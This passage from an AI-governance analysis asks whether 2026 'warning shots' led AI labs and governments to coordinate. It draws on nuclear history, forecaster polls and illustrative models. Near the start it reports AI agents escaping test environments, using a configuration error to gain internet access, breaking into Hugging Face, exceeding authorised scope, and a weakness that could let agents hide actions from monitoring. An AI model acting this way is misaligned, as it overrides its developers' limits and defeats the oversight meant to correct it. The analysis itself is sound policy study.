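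OpenAI's pauses responded more directly to incidents. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. In September another model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

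The eleven-day pause lasted less than a quarter of the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays in front. It put OpenAI at some disadvantage, but too little to show how the company would behave if safety required a long delay. Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI's word on some of the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this by late October.

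Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its six-week postponement of a training run in November was less directly linked to the break-ins. The postponement followed Amodei's call for pacing, which was partly a response to the attack on Hugging Face.

In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Those results were reason enough to hold it back, though the events of July had probably made OpenAI more willing to do so. A company that shelves a release can still use what it learned to build its next model.

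In August, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused, each in response to its own accidents. There is no sign that either made its pause conditional on the other's. Each company learned from its accidents without having to trust the other, so the pauses are weak evidence that warning shots help rivals coordinate.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors to check it again, and have an independent board committee review the results.

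The monitoring is meant, among other things, to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. This closely matches what went wrong in July, so the break-ins very likely influenced what the companies promised. It is less clear that the break-ins made policy stricter. In June, before the attack, Trump had already ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a step in the opposite direction, towards letting companies police themselves.

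The accord had few visible results in October and November. On 3 December, officials and the companies met to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first meeting of each board committee by 31 January. These controls could expose a company that ignores dangerous behaviour in its models, but they don't limit how capable its models may become. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

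A stronger response might come through existing law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies. Baker Botts links the investigation to the wave of break-ins, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. A government task force is also considering whether existing liability law could hold AI companies responsible for harm, and was due to report in about February 2027.

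### The dialogue between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while Beijing called it an AI dialogue. Both said the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold the next exchange no later than November.

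Such a channel makes sense after the events of July. If runaway American agents attacked a Chinese company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington could quickly explain. But both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which suggests they were already talking. The break-ins probably gave these talks more urgency and a concrete subject.

On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites a report by the Chinese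 state news agency Xinhua that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

The military agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, not how companies develop it. It also had a precedent unrelated to the break-ins, since Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on managing AI safety but gives no terms. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes only a promise of more cooperation on AI, with no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials also held a working session on testing. If they did not, the leaders' conversation was the exchange the two governments had promised for November.

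Rivalry continued alongside the talks. The United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips days before the meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected any global regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

### Why binding limits did not follow

By early December, the break-ins had not led to any binding limit on how capable a model American or Chinese companies may train or how far they may automate AI research. The leading companies also had not paused together under terms that each could verify.

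The warning may have been too mild to make rivals coordinate, since nobody was hurt. A worse incident might not have been enough either. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which a catastrophe harms everyone equally, whoever causes it. A racer that is sure its rival will deploy dangerous AI cannot escape the danger by waiting, so even a large danger gives it no reason to wait.

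Suppose, as a simplified example, that AI is worth 100 to whichever side deploys it first and nothing to the other, unless it causes a catastrophe, in which case each side loses 500. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, going first is worth 40 on average and coming second is worth −50. Now suppose a warning shot convinces both sides that the chance is 30%. Going first is then worth −80, so both would be better off if nobody deployed AI. But coming second is worth −150, so each side still prefers to go first.

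Tan calls the conditions in which this happens a "suicide region". He calculates that a government could eliminate it by making the deployer liable for the full cost to both racers, or by making the winner share enough of its gains. In his model, the task force's work on liability therefore matters more than another frightening incident would. Tan argues that liability could deter a company even though it couldn't pay damages after human extinction, because the company doesn't know whether a failure would cause extinction or just be very expensive.

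The result depends on each side's certainty that the other will go ahead. If either side could end the race by stopping, it would compare −80 with 0 and hold back. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and restraint becomes stable once the expected loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. A warning shot that raises the perceived risk could therefore make restraint stable. To use that opportunity, rivals would need the kind of tools that the employees' letter asked for.

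### Nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and after Cuba

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed the danger of nuclear weapons far more clearly than the break-ins showed the danger of AI, and only one country had the bomb. Countries still did not reach an agreement in 1946, which suggests that a terrible demonstration and a single country in the lead are not enough to produce one.

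The fear did make governments consider radical ideas, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. In March 1946, American experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's supply of bomb material and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would spread the plants across several countries so that no state would gain too much if the system collapsed.

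President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch's version would have ended the Security Council veto on nuclear matters and punished violators swiftly. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have given up secrets before the United States gave up much. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan to destroy all nuclear weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, which would have disarmed only the United States. In December the Soviet Union and Poland abstained on the Baruch Plan, and the other governments treated this as a veto.

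Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have secured international control of nuclear weapons. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, although two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure American leaders would have looked like a grave threat to Soviet leaders. Stalin does not seem to have feared either the bomb or an arms race. The attack on Hiroshima led him to speed up his programme, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

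This history is evidence against the idea that an early arrival of AI would make agreement easier by leaving fewer actors in the lead. The American monopoly was itself an obstacle, because the United States was reluctant to give it up and the Soviet Union would not stop trying to end it. In Gan's model, a clear lead makes a pause easier to enforce, but the two sides still have to agree on who gives up what first.

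The successful agreements came later, when there were more nuclear powers. Britain and France had both tested bombs by October 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The two set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial test ban with Britain in August. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, after China had also acquired the bomb.

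Diplomats had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, so much of the work was already done when the leaders became willing to sign after the missile crisis. In 2026, Washington and Beijing likewise began with a channel for emergencies, which is easy to accept because it doesn't limit either side. The test ban came a little over nine months after the crisis. A similar interval after the attack on Hugging Face would end in late April 2027, so it may be too soon to say that the 2026 warnings failed. But AI has no obvious counterpart to the detailed negotiations that preceded the test ban.

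Even the successes were partial, since France and China refused to sign the test ban and the superpowers went on building weapons. The world's stock of bombs had grown from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Humanity survived the 17 years between the Baruch Plan's presentation and the test ban, but if uncontrollable AI could arrive within a few years of the first serious warnings, there might be no time for a second attempt at an agreement.

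The comparison with AI is weak in other ways:

- A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack. By contrast, more capable AI has no obvious point at which it stops being useful, so a limit could cost the leader more.
- Limits on AI are harder to verify from a distance.
- States controlled early nuclear technology, which had little proven commercial value. Private companies lead AI development and earn a great deal from it.
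- Anyone can understand what a bomb does to a city, while the danger of an AI accident is harder to see and depends more on theory.

Some differences between 1946 and today favour an agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the great powers of 1946 knew less about each other and had more directly opposed interests than today's great powers. They also warned against relying on the outcome of a single case, because one large shock could have changed it. Their account is better evidence of how leaders respond to danger than of how likely an AI agreement is.

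The technology did not go out of control in either nuclear case. The bombs dropped on Japan worked as intended, and the danger in Cuba came from a confrontation between governments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how warning shots from misalignment differ from those that destabilise relations between states. The nuclear cases suggest that leaders respond when they fear each other's next move, but they don't show whether leaders would respond in the same way to an AI system that acted against its developer's instructions.

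### When a warning shot works

People can only respond to a warning shot if they know about it. The attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. If agents had deceived their developers without affecting anyone else's systems, outsiders would have known only what the company chose to tell them. Similarly, the Soviet Union hid a serious 1957 explosion at a nuclear plant near Kyshtym for about three decades, but it could not hide the 1986 Chernobyl disaster once monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout.

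They also have to interpret the event as misalignment. The July attack fits the definition, because the agents did something OpenAI had not intended, but it can also look like a computer security failure. The remedy for a security failure is a better barrier, and OpenAI spent its September pause improving its barriers. This was sensible, but containment could also make later failures less visible without changing the tendency that caused them. A company might then mistake the absence of incidents for success at alignment.

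A third interpretation is that the incident demonstrated the agents' power. Agents that can break into a well-defended company would be valuable to any government that could direct them. A leader who fears only his rivals therefore has a reason to hurry after seeing such an attack, as Stalin did after Hiroshima, even though a leader who fears losing control has a reason to slow down.

Finally, the warning has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI could stop its own training but not Anthropic's. The employees who signed the letter could not stop training at either company, so they appealed to the American government. The government could bind every American company but no Chinese one, and it chose a voluntary accord.

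The value of warning shots therefore depends on who leads. A secretive leader can conceal accidents in its own systems, and a careless one can admit to them and carry on. Suppose that each warning shot has a one in eight chance of leading to an effective agreement under a careful and open leader, but only a one in 16 chance under a careless or secretive one. Eight warning shots would then give about a 66% chance of agreement under the first leader and 40% under the second. The second would need about 16 to do as well. These figures are invented, and real warning shots are not independent. But they illustrate why more warning shots might not make up for a worse leader, since each one is less useful under that leader.

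Companies behind the leader can also provide warnings, however. In 2026, four companies disclosed break-ins within months of each other, so the general problem would have come to light even if one of them had stayed silent. Followers that are a few months behind will often see similar behaviour in their own models. The leader might distrust their reports, but governments and the public could still compare them. Followers' warnings help least when the leader is far ahead, because the most dangerous behaviour may then appear only in the leader's models.

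Laws that require companies to report incidents would make news of a warning shot depend less on the leading developer's honesty. China already has such a rule for AI companies. That rule would be of little use if the state owned the leading project, because the officials receiving the reports would answer to the same government that wanted the project to succeed.

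## How forecasters put numbers on a later arrival

In a forum thread, Lifland asked readers to estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives in each of five periods. He knew of many surveys on the risk from AI and on when it would arrive, but none on how the risk depends on the arrival date. His own estimates fell by five percentage points from each period to the next, from 65% for an arrival before 2025 to 45% for one after 2060.

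He also estimated how likely AGI was to arrive in each period. His five figures, weighted by those chances, average 50.45%, which matches the overall risk of about 50% he had started from. He called the figures a very rough translation of his intuitions.

### What the poll shows

Readers of both forums voted in one shared poll, and a commenter who hadn't realised this reported voting twice. Daniel Kokotajlo appears under two account names with identical answers. The accounts "Sharmake" and "Sharmake Farah" probably belong to one person too, though their later answers differ. Counting each of these people once leaves 45 respondents, including Lifland. The table summarises the answers in elifland's thread, using those from the "Sharmake Farah" account. Using the "Sharmake" answers instead would raise the last median from 31% to 34% and leave the others unchanged.

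| Arrival of AGI | Lifland's chance of arrival then | Lifland's risk | Median risk in the poll | Middle half of answers | Lowest and highest | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 86% | 73–95% | 3%, 99% | 38 |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 72% | 52–90% | 3%, 99% | 40 |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 65% | 41–75% | 3%, 96% | 41 |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 45% | 25–53% | 2%, 87% | 39 |
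| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 31% | 15–45% | 2%, 63% | 40 |

Most respondents thought the date mattered much more than Lifland did. From the midpoint of 2025–2030 to the midpoint of 2040–2060, the median risk falls by about 1.2 percentage points a year, and Lifland's by about 0.4. Changes in who answered explain little of the fall in the median. Among the 31 people who answered all five questions, the median falls from 85% to 34%.

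Of the 43 people who answered at least two questions, 41 gave a lower risk for the latest period they answered than for the earliest. One exception was sbowman, whose estimate fell from 25% before 2025 to 15% for the 2030s, then rose to 45% after 2060. The other was matthew.vandermerwe, who skipped the two middle periods and went from 28% for the earliest to 63% for the latest. They may have shared Lifland's worry about careless leaders or had other reasons, since the poll recorded only numbers.

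Respondents disagreed more about how large the risk is than about whether a later arrival would raise or lower it. For the 2030s, the middle half of the answers spans 34 percentage points, which is more than the median falls between that period and the next. Katja Grace and Kyle Gracey both expected a later arrival to be safer, but Grace's estimate falls from 12% for 2025–2030 to 4% after 2060, while Gracey's falls from 95% to 50%.

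### Who answered, and what they were asked

Lifland's readers chose whether to vote, and people who worry about AI are more likely to read such a thread. The audience at a public event at Harvard was also self-selected, and its median member put the chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power at about 50% before the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put it at 5%. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, but the two groups also answered slightly different questions more than two years apart.

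The poll is therefore a poor guide to what experts in general think about the size of the risk. It may be a better guide to whether they expect the risk to be lower if AI arrives later, since even the least worried respondents gave lower figures for later dates. But people who follow the same forums read the same arguments, so the 41 similar answers are not independent evidence.

The questions were also conditional on when AGI arrives, so the 27-point drop in the median between AGI in the late 2020s and AGI around 2050 includes anything forecasters would infer about the technology from a late arrival. It does not measure the effect of a policy of delay.

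Expectations about the date have also changed. In 2022 Lifland gave AGI a 91% chance of arriving after 2030. In November 2026 his current group, the AI Futures Project, published a forecast that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A 2035 arrival was slightly early by Lifland's old estimates but would be late by the new forecast. When he gave his 55% for the 2030s, he expected AGI to take that long without anyone having to slow down, so the figure may not apply to a 2035 arrival that followed years of deliberate restraint.

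### Other dangers during the wait

A delay that makes AI safer could still raise the total risk by leaving more time for other catastrophes. McAleese guessed that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, and compared that gain with estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about one in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Together with natural disasters and natural pandemics, these dangers add only about 0.003 percentage points a year. McAleese concluded that humanity could wait a thousand years if these dangers were the only concern.

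Ord was more worried about new technologies. His estimates for this century are one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen, and one in 50 for other human-made risks. Together these come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence might prevent most of these catastrophes, which is a reason to want it to arrive before the technologies that could cause them.

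Spread evenly over a century, that 8% comes to 0.08 points a year, less than a tenth of the gain McAleese expects from a year of alignment research. But the risk would not arrive evenly. Suppose a delay let people develop the means to engineer a pandemic before superintelligence could protect against it, and so added the full 3.3 points. A two-year delay would then do more harm than good, while a five-year delay would still have a net benefit of 1.7 points. The best answer would be to slow the other dangerous technologies too, as McAleese recommends, though he admits that coordinating this may be hard.

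He also shares part of Lifland's worry, because he thinks cheaper hardware could bring in developers that cannot pay for a safety team, and war or worsening relations between great powers could make coordination harder. McAleese puts no numbers on any of this, so his gain of one point a year leaves out the risk that less careful developers in the lead might add. If they added half a point a year, a delay would gain half as much as he estimated, and if they added more than one point, waiting would make AI more dangerous. McAleese wrote the paper as a final course project and meant his guesses to be only roughly the right size.

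### What the future would be worth

In January 2026, Forethought estimated how much the future would be worth without an AI takeover, depending on when AI research becomes fully automated. By its figures, the future would be worth about 30% to 50% more if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, and about 55% to 90% more than if it came by 2045.

Two researchers, whom Forethought identifies as Mia and Will, estimated the chance of avoiding each of four kinds of failure and multiplied the estimates. A product of 1 would mean a future close to the best possible.

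| Chance of success (Mia / Will) | By 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and can bargain with those who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
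| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Each estimate assumes success in the rows above it. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. With that correction, on Mia's figures, the future is worth about 75% more after automation by 2035 than after automation by 2045, instead of the published 93%. Will's figures give about 60% with or without recalculation.

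Authoritarian influence is the main reason the value falls after 2035. Mia expects a decisive Chinese advantage to become more likely with time, and thinks such an advantage would have a 50% chance of leaving fewer than 20 people in control. Mia's estimate of the same risk from a decisive American advantage falls from 22% in 2027 to 7% in 2045, because a slower takeoff gives people more time to prevent a coup. China's contribution to the total risk therefore rises from about five of 24 percentage points in 2027 to 25 of about 27 in 2045.

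If a Chinese lead carried only the same risk of a coup as an American one, the chance of avoiding such a concentration of power would be about 79% in 2027, 92% in 2035 and 94% in 2045. So a late arrival looks bad on that row because of a judgement about the Chinese government. Similar judgements affect other rows, since Will thinks people with good enough values are less likely to hold power under a Chinese lead, and Mia thinks open societies reflect better. But Mia also said that a state with tight control of information might protect people from AI-made ideologies.

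If automation arrives by 2027, the main fear is that a very fast takeoff would let a few people seize power. The number of people in power also affects the row about values. A group of 100 wouldn't count as an extreme concentration of power, but it is less likely than a large public to include anyone with good values.

Mia and Will had expected later arrivals to look better, but changed their minds when they saw how much difference a Chinese lead made. They warn that a slightly different model could rank the 2027 scenario first.

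#### Combining risk and value

Forethought's values apply only if AI doesn't take over, so a full comparison must also include the chance of avoiding a takeover. The poll's median chance of avoiding an AI-caused catastrophe is a rough substitute. It rises from 28% for an arrival in 2025–2030 to 35% for 2030–2040 and 55% for 2040–2060. An arrival in 2035 therefore looks better than one in 2027 on both measures.

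If transformative AI arrives in 2045 instead of 2035, the estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by a factor of 1.57, but the value of the future falls by a factor of about 1.6 by Will's figures, so the effects nearly cancel. By Mia's figures, the loss of value is somewhat larger than the gain in safety. Lifland's estimates have the chance of avoiding catastrophe rising only from 45% to 50%, far too little to make up for the loss of value in Will's or Mia's figures.

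This combination probably counts some dangers twice, because an AI-assisted coup could count as both an AI-caused catastrophe in the poll and an extreme concentration of power in Forethought's model. It also mixes guesses that different people made more than three years apart. Still, it shows that someone could accept that a later arrival makes AI safer but still prefer 2035 to 2045, even without believing that late leaders would neglect alignment.

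### The pace that AI researchers prefer

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about the future of AI since 2016. In its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. Researchers also disagreed about this in the previous edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

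Not everyone who was concerned about the risk wanted delay. About half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. If the people who answered the question about pace had similar views, at least a sixth of them saw a risk that large and still did not want AI to slow down. Respondents agreed much more on safety research, which 72% wanted to increase.

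The question was about the global pace, so it best matches a case where technical progress is slow or everyone joins a slowdown. A researcher could prefer slower progress worldwide and still oppose a halt by one careful company. The answers therefore give little information about Lifland's fear that the leaders would change.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio says that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this one may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. The answers also depended on the question's wording, with a median date of 2042 for machines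 that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

Opinion may have shifted since December 2024, which was well before AI agents broke into outside organisations. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which almost 40% wanted to slow it. Both articles may describe the same survey, in which case the rest of the majority wanted to stop development. The Cybernews survey had few respondents and asked different questions from those asked in 2024, so it can't establish how far opinion has moved since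 then.

### An illustrative calculation

None of these forecasts includes an estimate of the chance of coordination. Such an estimate would require the chance *q* that the leader cares about alignment, the chance *a* of coordination if it does, and the chance *b* of coordination if it does not. The overall chance of coordination is then *q·a* + (1 − *q*)·*b*. All the numbers below are invented.

| | *q* | *a* | *b* | Chance of coordination |
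|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 22.5% |
| Late arrival, with large gains under either leader | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 29% |
| Late arrival, with a smaller gain under a caring leader only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 19% |

In both late cases, the chance of a caring leader falls from 70% to 40%. If nothing else changed, this would lower the chance of coordination from 22.5% to 15%. To make up for this, the extra years have to add at least 7.5 points through warning shots, better ways to check compliance, or laws. They add 14 points in the more hopeful case and 4 in the other.

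If *a* stays at 0.4, a late arrival does better than an early one only if *b* rises above about 0.11. If *b* stays at 0.05, *a* has to rise above about 0.49. An uncaring leader is more likely than a caring one in the late cases, so raising *b* by a point helps one and a half times as much as raising *a* by the same amount. A law that binds a reluctant leader could therefore help more than giving a willing leader another reason to sign.

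The result also depends on how far *q*, the chance of a caring leader, falls. A late arrival is better if *q* stays above about 21% with the gains in the hopeful case, or above 50% with the smaller gains in the other case. A slowdown that everyone joins might leave *q* at 70%, and even the smaller gains would then raise the chance of coordination to 29.5%. If a careful company halts alone and loses its lead within months, *q* may fall before the extra time has improved *a* or *b*.
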